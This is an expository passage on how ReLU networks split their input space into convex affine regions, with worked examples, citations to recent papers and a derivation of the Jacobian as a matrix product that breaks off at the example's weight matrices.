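# Piecewise-linear geometry of ReLU networks and what input gradients say about them

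## What does a ReLU network compute, and what do its gradient and Hessian measure?

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Most networks alternate between computing weighted sums of the numbers so far and applying a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each sum separately. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

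Earlier networks commonly used smooth S-shaped curves instead. In their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) credit part of the change to experiments from 2010 and 2011 in which ReLU gave competitive results. They describe ReLU as the most common activation function today, although many language models use smooth variants of it. ReLU also has a mathematical advantage. It consists of two straight pieces, so a network that combines it with weighted sums can bend only at sharp creases. Between the creases the network is linear, so the linear approximations that calculus gives for most functions are exact there.

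### Neurons, layers and logits

The smallest unit of the network is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias. The result is its pre-activation, written $z$:

$$z = w \cdot x + b.$$

A neuron adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs to get the pre-activation $z$, and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max\{0, z\}$. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −3. For the input (4, 1), the pre-activation is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the ReLU is on and the neuron outputs 4. For the input (1, 1), the pre-activation is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so the ReLU is off and the neuron outputs 0.

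A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Stacking their weights as the rows of a matrix $W$ and their biases in a vector $b$ gives all the pre-activations of the layer at once, as $Wx + b$. The outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next, so a network with $L$ layers computes

$$f(x) = W_L\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{L-1} \cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) \cdots + b_{L-1}\big) + b_L,$$

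where ReLU acts on every entry of a vector separately. All layers except the last are hidden layers. The last layer has no ReLU, a convention that Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) adopt in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* and that is usual in this literature. It allows the outputs to be negative.

A network that classifies handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and ten outputs, one per digit. With a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, the first layer has 78,400 weights and 100 biases and the second has 1,000 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 79,510 parameters. Image classifiers in practice are usually convolutional: each neuron takes input from only a patch of the image, and many neurons share the same weights. Huchette and colleagues treat these networks as a special case of the formula above, with many weights equal to zero or to one another.

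The ten outputs of the digit network are its logits. They are raw scores and can be any real numbers. To get probabilities, most classifiers pass them through one further function, the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Here, "the output" of a ReLU network means the logits, before any softmax, because the softmax is smoothly curved rather than piecewise linear. The softmax preserves order, so the largest logit belongs to the most probable class.

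### Linear and affine

A function $f$ is linear, in the strict sense, if $f(\alpha x + \beta y) = \alpha f(x) + \beta f(y)$ for all inputs $x, y$ and all numbers $\alpha, \beta$. Every such function is multiplication by a matrix. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, called the offset, as in $Wx + b$. With one input and one output, the graph of an affine function is a straight line, and the function is linear only if that line passes through the origin. For example, $3x$ is linear, but $3x + 2$ is affine and not linear, since doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 5 to 8, not 10.

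Papers on ReLU networks almost always say "piecewise linear" when they mean piecewise affine. The difference matters when asking whether slopes alone determine the output, because the output also depends on each piece's constant offset. Removing the biases does not make a network linear. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) notes that networks without biases satisfy $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$ for every $\lambda \geq 0$. However, these networks need not preserve addition. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1, whereas ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

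Without any activation function the layers would add nothing. Two affine maps in a row give

$$W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which is again one affine map, and the same holds for a hundred layers. There are very simple things that an affine map cannot do. One is the "exclusive or" function of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 when both or neither are. Any affine function $g$ satisfies $g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1)$, but exclusive or would need 0 on the left and 2 on the right. Two ReLUs are enough to repair this: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ takes the right value at all four points.

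### The input gradient and the training gradient

The derivative of a function of one variable is its slope, the limit of $(f(x+h) - f(x))/h$ as $h$ shrinks to zero. A function of many variables has a partial derivative for each variable, which measures how fast the output changes when only that variable moves. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of all the partial derivatives. It also gives the slope in any other direction, since moving along a vector $v$ changes the output at the rate $\nabla f(x) \cdot v$.

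A network with several outputs has a gradient for each output, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients. For the digit network, the Jacobian has ten rows and 784 columns. The entry in the row for "7" and the column for a given pixel is the rate at which the logit for "7" changes as that pixel gets brighter.

We compute the input gradient by holding the weights and biases fixed and differentiating an output with respect to the input. The more familiar gradient is the one used in training, where the data stay fixed and we differentiate a loss function with respect to every weight and bias. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. Backpropagation computes this gradient, and gradient descent then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For one image, the training gradient of the digit network has 79,510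 entries, and the input gradient of one logit has 784.

The gradient with respect to the input differs from the gradient with respect to the weights even for a single matrix product $Wx$. The derivative of $Wx$ with respect to $x$ is the weight matrix $W$, while the derivative of its $i$-th entry with respect to $W_{ij}$ is the input $x_j$ (Scardapane, 2024, *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*). Below, "gradient" alone means the input gradient.

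### Taylor expansion, remainder and Hessian

Knowing the value and the gradient at a point $x_0$, one can guess the function nearby by pretending that the slope never changes. This guess is the first-order Taylor expansion, and the amount by which it misses is the remainder $R$:

$$f(x_0 + \Delta) = \underbrace{f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot \Delta}_{\text{first-order expansion}} + R(\Delta).$$

The expansion is the tangent line to the graph, or the tangent plane with more inputs. For a smooth function, the remainder shrinks faster than the step $\Delta$, so the approximation is good close to $x_0$. Its accuracy at a given distance depends on how quickly the slope changes.

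The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along input $i$ changes as input $j$ moves. Each output has its own Hessian, with as many rows and columns as there are inputs, so the Hessian of one logit of the digit network has 614,656 entries. Adding the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$ to the first-order expansion gives the second-order expansion, which accounts for the function's curvature at $x_0$ as well as its slope.

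The function $x^2$ shows what the first-order expansion leaves behind. Expanding the square gives

$$(x_0 + h)^2 = x_0^2 + 2x_0 h + h^2.$$

The first two terms on the right are the expansion, with slope $2x_0$, and the remainder is $h^2$. The second derivative of $x^2$ is 2 everywhere, so half the second derivative times $h^2$ is exactly the remainder. Scardapane's example is $x^2 - 1.5x$ at the point 0.5. A step of 0.01 takes the function to −0.5049 and the tangent line to −0.5050. The error is 0.0001, again the square of the step, because subtracting $1.5x$ changes the slope but not the second derivative.

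ReLU($x$), by contrast, equals $x$ with slope 1 when $x$ is positive, and 0 with slope 0 when $x$ is negative. Its expansion at $x_0 = 1$ is therefore $1 + 1 \cdot (x - 1) = x$, which equals the function itself for all positive $x$. The table compares the two functions and their expansions at 1.

| $x$ | $x^2$ | Expansion $2x - 1$ | Remainder | ReLU($x$) | Expansion $x$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
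| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 121 | 21 | 100 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The first-order expansion of $x^2$ at 1 is exact only at 1, and its error grows with distance. The expansion of ReLU at 1 is exact ten units to the right but wrong two units to the left. Whether it is exact depends on whether the step crosses the kink at zero, not on how long the step is. An expansion of ReLU at −1 predicts 0 everywhere, so it is exact for all negative inputs and wrong for all positive ones.

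The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where even the first derivative does not exist because the slope is 1 to the right and 0 to the left. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls ReLU a hinge rather than a jump, since the two sides meet and only the slope changes abruptly. ReLU's second derivative is therefore zero "almost everywhere", which means that the inputs where this fails form a set of zero volume, just as a single point has no length and a line on a sheet of paper has no area.

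A function whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere on a line can still bend up, down or both. It is guaranteed to be affine only if the second derivative is zero at every point. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) gives the example of a staircase that steps up at 1 and again at 2. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, but it is not convex, meaning that some straight line between two points of its graph passes below the graph. ReLU networks can't jump like a staircase, but −ReLU($x$) is continuous and also not convex, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at 0. In both cases the second derivative doesn't capture the bending, which happens only at isolated points.

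### Where curvature does appear

The second derivative of the logits with respect to the input is zero within each linear region, but it need not be zero for other functions of the input or when the logits are differentiated with respect to the parameters. For example, a network with one input and one hidden neuron, $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, equals $w_2 w_1 x$ whenever its ReLU is on. This is linear in $x$, with slope $w_2 w_1$, but its mixed second derivative with respect to the two weights is $x$, which is not zero. Alexandr and Montúfar state more generally that the output is piecewise linear in the input but piecewise polynomial in the parameters, with a degree equal to the number of layers. *Perturbative adaptive importance sampling for Bayesian LOO cross-validation* (2024) finds that the Hessian with respect to the weights is sparse but not zero.

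The softmax is the other source of curvature. Suppose that a network has two logits which near some input equal $x$ and 0. The probability of the first class is then $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve, although both logits are straight lines. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) worked out the consequence for the training loss in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. They took the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and differentiated it twice with respect to the input. Setting aside the kinks, which have zero volume, they obtained

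$$H_{\text{loss}} = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the class probabilities on its diagonal. No second derivative of the logits occurs in the formula, because it is zero. All the curvature comes from the middle factor, which belongs to the softmax and the loss. In the two-logit example the formula reduces to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. This is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely and falls towards zero as the network becomes confident. A paper that reports a nonzero input Hessian for a ReLU network may therefore be quite correct, if the quantity it differentiates is a loss or a probability.

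A single ReLU has one kink, and its formula shows where. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the kinks divide the input space into regions, and we can't tell just by looking at the weights how close an input is to the nearest kink. We can run the network on that input and compute the logits and their gradients there. What can we learn from them about the network around the input, and how far from the input does it remain true?

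## How does a ReLU network divide its input space into convex regions?

For any input, each ReLU in a network is either on or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern, and all the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, or region for short. Regions meet at the boundary, the set of inputs at which some neuron's pre-activation is zero. A network with $N$ hidden neurons has at most $2^N$ regions, one for each possible pattern. Each region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

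A network with two inputs and four ReLUs is small enough to check this by hand. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$
$$a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + 2a_2 - 2), \qquad a_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2 - 1),$$
$$f = 3a_3 - a_4 + 1.$$

We write $z_1$ to $z_4$ for the four pre-activations. At the input (2, 1), $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$, so $z_3 = 1 + 4 - 2 = 3$ and $z_4 = 1 - 2 - 1 = -2$. The first three ReLUs are on and the fourth is off, a pattern we abbreviate as 1110. The output is $3 \cdot 3 - 0 + 1 = 10$.

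Which other inputs have the pattern 1110? For $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be on, the input must satisfy $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1 > 0$. Each condition keeps the points on one side of a straight line. The second layer looks harder, because $z_3$ and $z_4$ depend on $a_1$ and $a_2$, which have kinks. But as long as both first-layer ReLUs are on, $a_1$ is just $x_1 - x_2$ and $a_2$ is just $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Substituting these gives

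$$z_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 - 4, \qquad z_4 = -2x_2,$$

so the remaining conditions are $3x_1 + x_2 > 4$ and $x_2 > 0$. These are again the two sides of straight lines. The region of the pattern 1110 is the set of inputs that satisfy all four inequalities. It has only three sides, because any input that satisfies the other three also satisfies $x_1 + x_2 > 1$.

### Why every region is convex

The same substitution works in a network of any depth. Fix an activation pattern, and let $D_k$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For inputs with this pattern, applying ReLU to the layer's pre-activations is the same as multiplying them by $D_k$. The first layer's pre-activations are $W_1 x + b_1$, which is affine in the input. If those of layer $k$ are $V_k x + c_k$, then those of the next layer are

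$$W_{k+1} D_k (V_k x + c_k) + b_{k+1} = V_{k+1}x + c_{k+1},$$

with $V_{k+1} = W_{k+1}D_kV_k$ and $c_{k+1} = W_{k+1}D_kc_k + b_{k+1}$. So every pre-activation in the network is an affine function of the input, and so is the output.

Each hidden neuron therefore contributes one inequality, $z > 0$ if the neuron is on in the pattern and $z < 0$ if it is off, where $z$ is now affine. The inputs that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the part of the space on one side of a flat surface. (If the affine function is constant, either every input satisfies the inequality or none does.) The region is the intersection of these half-spaces. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) derive this description in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* by multiplying out the recursion, and note that networks with convolutional and residual layers and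 average or max pooling are also piecewise affine.

We can use the affine formulas to decide which inputs have the chosen activation pattern without circular reasoning, because each layer's formulas depend only on the pattern in earlier layers. An input that satisfies all the first-layer inequalities has the chosen first-layer pattern, so the second-layer formulas are valid for it. If it also satisfies the second-layer inequalities, the third-layer formulas are valid, and so on to the last hidden layer.

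Convexity follows in one line. Suppose that $g$ is affine and positive at two points $p$ and $q$. At any point between them,

$$g(tp + (1-t)q) = t\,g(p) + (1-t)\,g(q) > 0 \qquad (0 \le t \le 1),$$

so the whole segment lies in the half-space. A segment with both ends in a region therefore satisfies every one of the region's inequalities. An intersection of finitely many half-spaces is called a convex polyhedron, and it may extend to infinity.

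Many papers instead define regions as the connected parts of the input space that remain when we remove the boundary. The two definitions agree because each pattern's region is convex, and therefore connected, and we cannot move from one pattern's region to another without some pre-activation passing through zero.

The boundary usually has zero volume, so the regions cover almost all of the input space. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* points out an exception, which would also occur in the example network if the bias of $a_3$ were 0 instead of −2. Then $z_3 = a_1 + 2a_2$ would be exactly zero wherever $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both off, and the "boundary" of $a_3$ would fill a quarter of the plane. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) states that this happens with probability zero, but it can still happen in a network designed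 without biases, because when a whole layer is off, the next layer receives only zeros.

### The ten regions of the example

The lines $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into quarters. The second layer cuts each quarter differently.

Where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both off, $z_3 = -2$ and $z_4 = -1$, so this quarter is a single region. Where only $a_2$ is on, $z_3 = 2a_2 - 2$ changes sign but $z_4 = -a_2 - 1$ is always negative, which gives two regions. Where only $a_1$ is on, $z_3 = a_1 - 2$ and $z_4 = a_1 - 1$, so $a_4$ turns on at $a_1 = 1$ and $a_3$ at $a_1 = 2$, which gives three regions. Where both are on, all four on/off combinations of $a_3$ and $a_4$ occur, which gives four regions. The total is ten regions out of sixteen conceivable on/off patterns.

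| Pattern | Inputs | $f(x)$ | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | $x_1 < x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 < 1$ | $1$ | 2 |
| 0100 | $x_1 < x_2$, $1 < x_1 + x_2 < 2$ | $1$ | 3 |
| 0110 | $x_1 < x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 2$ | $6x_1 + 6x_2 - 11$ | 2 |
| 1000 | $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, $0 < x_1 - x_2 < 1$ | $1$ | 3 |
| 1001 | $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, $1 < x_1 - x_2 < 2$ | $-x_1 + x_2 + 2$ | 3 |
| 1011 | $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, $x_1 - x_2 > 2$ | $2x_1 - 2x_2 - 4$ | 2 |
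| 1100 | $x_1 > x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $3x_1 + x_2 < 4$, $x_2 > 0$ | $1$ | 4 |
| 1101 | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $3x_1 + x_2 < 4$, $x_2 < 0$ | $2x_2 + 1$ | 3 |
| 1110 | $x_1 > x_2$, $3x_1 + x_2 > 4$, $x_2 > 0$ | $9x_1 + 3x_2 - 11$ | 3 |
| 1111 | $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, $3x_1 + x_2 > 4$, $x_2 < 0$ | $9x_1 + 5x_2 - 11$ | 3 |

The table leaves out redundant inequalities. Its last column counts the regions on the other side of each region's edges.

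Each of the six missing patterns would require inequalities that contradict one another. For 1010, the input would need $a_1 > 2$ to turn $a_3$ on and $a_1 < 1$ to keep $a_4$ off. Even a single hidden layer can have impossible patterns. In the exclusive-or network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the second ReLU can't be on while the first is off, so only three of the four patterns occur. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues found the same pattern missing in a version of this network in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020).

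The neurons that are on in one layer also limit how finely later layers can divide a region, which Huchette and colleagues describe as a bottleneck. If only one neuron in a layer is on, the next layer receives a single varying number, so two neurons in that next layer can split the region into at most three pieces, not four.

### Why the boundaries of later layers bend

The boundary of a first-layer neuron is the set where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane in general. Within each first-layer region, the boundary of a second-layer neuron is also flat, because the neuron's pre-activation is affine there. This affine function changes from one region to the next, so the boundary changes direction when it crosses between them.

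The boundary of $a_4$ bends where $a_2$ turns on. Where only $a_1$ is on, $z_4 = x_1 - x_2 - 1$, so the boundary is the line $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, which rises at 45 degrees through (0, −1) to (1, 0). There it meets the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where $a_2$ turns on. Beyond that line, $z_4 = -2x_2$, so the boundary runs horizontally to the right along $x_2 = 0$.

In general, when an earlier neuron with pre-activation $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ turns on, it adds $v_j(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$ to the pre-activation of a neuron in the next layer, where $v_j$ is the weight between the two. The added term is zero where the earlier neuron turns on, so the later neuron's boundary has no gap there. But the gradient of the later neuron's pre-activation changes by $v_j w_j$, which tilts the boundary. For $a_4$, the weight from $a_2$ is −1 and $w_2 = (1, 1)$, so the gradient of $z_4$ changes from (1, −1) to (0, −2).

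Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, except in a set of networks with zero volume. Their theorem assumes that neighbouring regions never share an affine function. The example network doesn't meet this assumption, but its boundaries behave in the same way. The boundary of $a_3$ bends at (1, 1), where it crosses that of $a_1$, and at (1.5, −0.5), where it crosses that of $a_2$. It also crosses the boundary of $a_4$ at (4/3, 0), but neither bends there because $a_3$ and $a_4$ are in the same layer.

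The bends therefore carry information about the weights. Someone who can only query a network for its outputs can search for its boundaries, use the bends to tell which neurons come earlier, and compute the weights between neurons from how sharply the boundaries bend. Rolnick and Körding used this method to recover the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. They recovered the weights only up to reordering the neurons and rescaling their weights, neither of which affects the output.

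Such a boundary is usually called a "bent hyperplane", although it can look quite unlike a hyperplane. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network whose three first-layer lines enclose a triangle and divide the plane into seven regions. The boundary of one second-layer neuron forms a closed ring of six segments around the triangle. It cuts each of the six outer regions in two and leaves the triangle whole, making thirteen regions in total.

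We can build the partition one layer at a time. We start with the whole input space, cut it along the first layer's hyperplanes, then cut each resulting region along the flat pieces of the second layer's boundaries, and repeat for each later layer. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses this construction to define a network's canonical polyhedral complex, which consists of the regions and all the faces, edges and corners where they meet.

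### Regions and affine pieces

Because the output is affine on each region, we can write the whole network as a list of regions with one affine function each. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, put this in a single formula,

$$f(x) = \sum_{P} \mathbf{1}_P(x)\,(W_P x + b_P),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_P(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in the region $P$ and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula requires the affine functions to be different. In the example, the regions 0000, 0100, 1000 and 1100 all have $f = 1$, and they meet at (0.5, 0.5). An observer who saw only the output could not tell them apart.

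An affine piece is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. The four regions where $f = 1$ and the edges between them form one piece. The network computes a different affine function on each of the other six regions, so the example network has ten regions but seven pieces.

Pieces need not be convex. The inputs (1.3, 0.05) and (0.1, −0.85) both give $f = 1$, but their midpoint (0.7, −0.4) lies in the region 1001 and gives $f = 0.9$. The line between them cuts across the corner at (1, 0), where the boundary of $a_4$ bends. The convexity proof therefore has to be about activation patterns, not the output. Papers use "linear region" for both pieces and activation regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) defines the two separately and notes that the literature often conflates them.

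To see when the two notions coincide, suppose that two neighbouring regions differ only in the state of neuron $j$. Their affine functions differ by $c_j z_j$, where $c_j$ measures how strongly the neuron's output affects $f$. To compute $c_j$, we multiply the weights along each path from the neuron to the output that passes only through ReLUs that are on, and add up the products. Between the regions 1001 and 1101, for example, $a_2$ turns on and reaches the output only through $a_4$. The product of the weights on this path is $(-1)(-1) = 1$, so $f$ should gain $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which matches the table.

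If there is at least one such path, $c_j$ is zero only when the weights cancel, which happens on a set of weights with zero volume. If there is no such path, $c_j$ is zero whatever the weights are. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, every neuron feeds the output directly, so regions and pieces coincide for almost all weights. In a deeper fully connected network, they coincide for almost all weights as long as no region turns off every neuron in a later layer.

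This condition can fail for many networks. In the example, $a_3$ and $a_4$ are both off throughout the piece with $f = 1$, so switching $a_1$ or $a_2$ there has no effect on the output. Changing all the weights and biases slightly would move the edges of the piece a little but not split it. Rolnick and Körding note that their assumption fails in the same case, when a layer outputs only zeros.

### Every continuous piecewise-affine function is a ReLU network

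A ReLU network has finitely many regions and its output is continuous, so it computes a continuous function with finitely many affine pieces. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines these functions without mentioning regions, as continuous functions whose value at every point equals the value of at least one affine function from a finite list. This rules out a staircase, which jumps, and a zigzag that continues forever, which needs infinitely many affine functions.

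The converse also holds. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proved that some ReLU network computes every such function exactly. The proof starts from the maximum of two numbers, which needs only one ReLU besides a copy of $x$:

$$\max(x, y) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x).$$

One hidden layer of three neurons can compute the maximum of two numbers, because $\max(x, y) = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ and $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For $k$ numbers, the network can take the maximum of each pair, then pair the results and repeat until one number is left, which takes $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ hidden layers.

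*Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) explains a theorem, published by Wang and Sun in 2005, that every continuous piecewise-affine function of $n$ inputs is a weighted sum of maxima, each over at most $n + 1$ affine functions. A network can compute all the maxima in parallel and add them up in its last layer, so $\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$ hidden layers are enough. A function of two inputs therefore needs at most two hidden layers, however many pieces it has.

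The construction may use more neurons or layers than necessary. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* gives no tight bound on the number of neurons needed. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) notes that if some number of hidden layers is enough to compute the maximum of $n + 1$ numbers, it is also enough to represent every continuous piecewise-affine function of $n$ inputs. These results concern exact representation, but one sufficiently wide hidden layer can closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs.

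The converse establishes that the class of functions is the same, but a network's regions need not match the pieces of the function it computes. Any ReLU network that computes the example's $f$ must divide the piece where $f = 1$ into at least two regions, because that piece is not convex and every region is.

### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi study how the regions are arranged, using a graph with one node per region and an edge between any two regions that share a face. A face is a flat part of a region's boundary with one dimension fewer than the region, such as a side of a polygon. Crossing a face switches exactly one neuron on or off, so the activation patterns of neighbouring regions differ in one place.

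Their theorems cover fully connected ReLU networks whose weights meet two conditions. The hyperplanes of each layer must be in general position within that layer's input space, so no two are parallel, and in a network with $d$ inputs, at most $d$ boundaries may meet at a point. All weights except a set of zero volume satisfy these conditions.

Under these assumptions, the average number of neighbours per region is at most $2d$, regardless of the network's width and depth. For comparison, each cube in a $d$-dimensional grid has exactly $2d$ faces. The ten regions in the example have an average of 2.8 neighbours, below the bound of 4 for two inputs.

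The proof adds one neuron at a time. Suppose that a network has $R'$ regions and $F'$ faces, and that we add a neuron to its last hidden layer. The new neuron's boundary consists of $r$ flat pieces, which meet one another along $e$ lower-dimensional edges. Each piece cuts one old region in two, and each edge cuts one old face in two. The new totals are therefore

$$R = R' + r, \qquad F = F' + r + e.$$

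In the example, the first three neurons give 7 regions and 9 faces. The boundary of $a_4$ has 3 straight pieces that meet at 2 points, so adding $a_4$ gives $7 + 3 = 10$ regions and $9 + 3 + 2 = 14$ faces.

Now assume that the theorem already holds for fewer neurons. Every face lies between two regions, so the average number of neighbours is $2F'/R'$, and the assumption says that $F' \le dR'$. The new boundary is itself a partitioned space with one dimension less, so $e \le (d-1)r$ for the same reason. Together these give

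$$F \le dR' + r + (d-1)r = d(R' + r) = dR,$$

and the average $2F/R$ is still at most $2d$. The theorem is easy to check for one neuron and for one input, and from there the argument extends to any network.

An individual region can have far more neighbours than the average, up to one for each hidden neuron, and it has at least $\min(n_1, d)$, where $n_1$ is the width of the first hidden layer. These limits matter when the network has many inputs and few neurons. For the digit network with 784 pixels and a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, both limits are 100, so every region has exactly 100 neighbours. The bound of $2d$ on the average is 1,568 for this network, which is uninformative. That bound becomes informative only when the hidden neurons outnumber the inputs by more than two to one. Gaines and Bi prove that, in a network with a single hidden layer, the average approaches $2d$ as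 the layer gets wider.

They also bound the graph's diameter, the most faces that a shortest path between two regions has to cross. A straight line between two inputs crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so with $m$ neurons in each layer, it passes through at most $m + 1$ regions of the first layer. Inside each of these regions, the second layer's boundaries are flat, so the line again crosses each at most once. Repeating the argument for $\ell$ hidden layers gives a bound of $(m+1)^\ell$. This bound doesn't depend on the input dimension, even though the number of regions can grow exponentially with it. In the example, the bound is $3^2 = 9$ and the actual diameter is 4, which is the distance from 0000 to 1111, for instance.

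To test the bounds, Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and then listed every region. Their search starts from the pattern of any one input. For each neuron, it solves a small optimisation problem to check whether the neuron's inequality forms a face of the region or is redundant. If it forms a face, switching that neuron gives the pattern of a neighbouring region, and the search continues from there. The table shows their results for the smallest and largest networks.

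| Inputs $d$ | Bound $2d$ | Average neighbours, 1 layer of 4 | Average neighbours, 4 layers of 16 | Estimated diameter, 4 layers of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.91 | 3.94 | 80.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.73 | 5.91 | 81.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 7.85 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.00 | 9.80 | 70.9 |

The averages come close to $2d$ even in networks with only 64 hidden neurons. The diameter hardly depends on the number of inputs, as the theory suggests, but it is about a thousand times smaller than the bound of $17^4 = 83{,}521$. Each diameter is estimated as the midpoint between computed upper and lower limits, and these estimates seem to be too high. For a single layer of 16 neurons, they range from 19 to 23, but the true diameter is 16, because two regions on opposite sides of all 16 hyperplanes are 16 crossings apart and no two regions are further apart.

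Gaines and Bi also examined which regions contain real data, using the MNIST handwritten digits, the CIFAR10 photographs and a set of California house prices. In all three, regions containing training data tended to have more than $2d$ neighbours, so they were better connected than the average region. The evidence for images is limited because they analysed only the last layers of the MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, which receive 5 and 10 numbers respectively rather than the pixels. They also had to stop the search after 8 million regions for CIFAR10 and the house prices. They do not know why training has this effect. Size may be part of the explanation, since a large region is more likely to contain a data point and may also have more faces.

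## Why is the first-order Taylor expansion exact inside a region?

On each region the network computes a single affine function, and the first-order Taylor expansion of an affine function is the function itself. The expansion at any input is therefore exact throughout that input's region. To use it, we need the function's slope and offset. We found these for the ten regions of the example by substituting one layer into the next, which is impractical by hand for a network with thousands of ReLUs. A product of matrices gives the same answer, and backpropagation computes that product.

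### The slope as a product of matrices

At any input that is not on the boundary, we can replace the ReLUs of each layer $k$ with $D_k$, the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros from the convexity proof:

$$f(x) = W_L D_{L-1}\big(W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(W_1 x + b_1) \cdots + b_{L-1}\big) + b_L.$$

The matrices $D_k$ depend on the input, but only through its activation pattern. Within a region they are constant, and we can multiply out the brackets to get $f(x) = Jx + c$, with

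$$J = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1, \qquad c = b_L + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots W_{k+1} D_k b_k.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, which for a single output is the gradient written as a row. The offset $c$ is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the weight and on/off matrices that come after it. Chen, Garudadri and Rao call this replacement "un-rectifying" the network in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022), and trace it to a 2014 paper by Pascanu and colleagues. Rahaman and colleagues write the slope as the same product, but they mistakenly set a column of a layer's weight matrix to zero for each inactive neuron in that layer. It should be the row, and the error could confuse anyone who implements the formula.

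In the example network, the weight matrices are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

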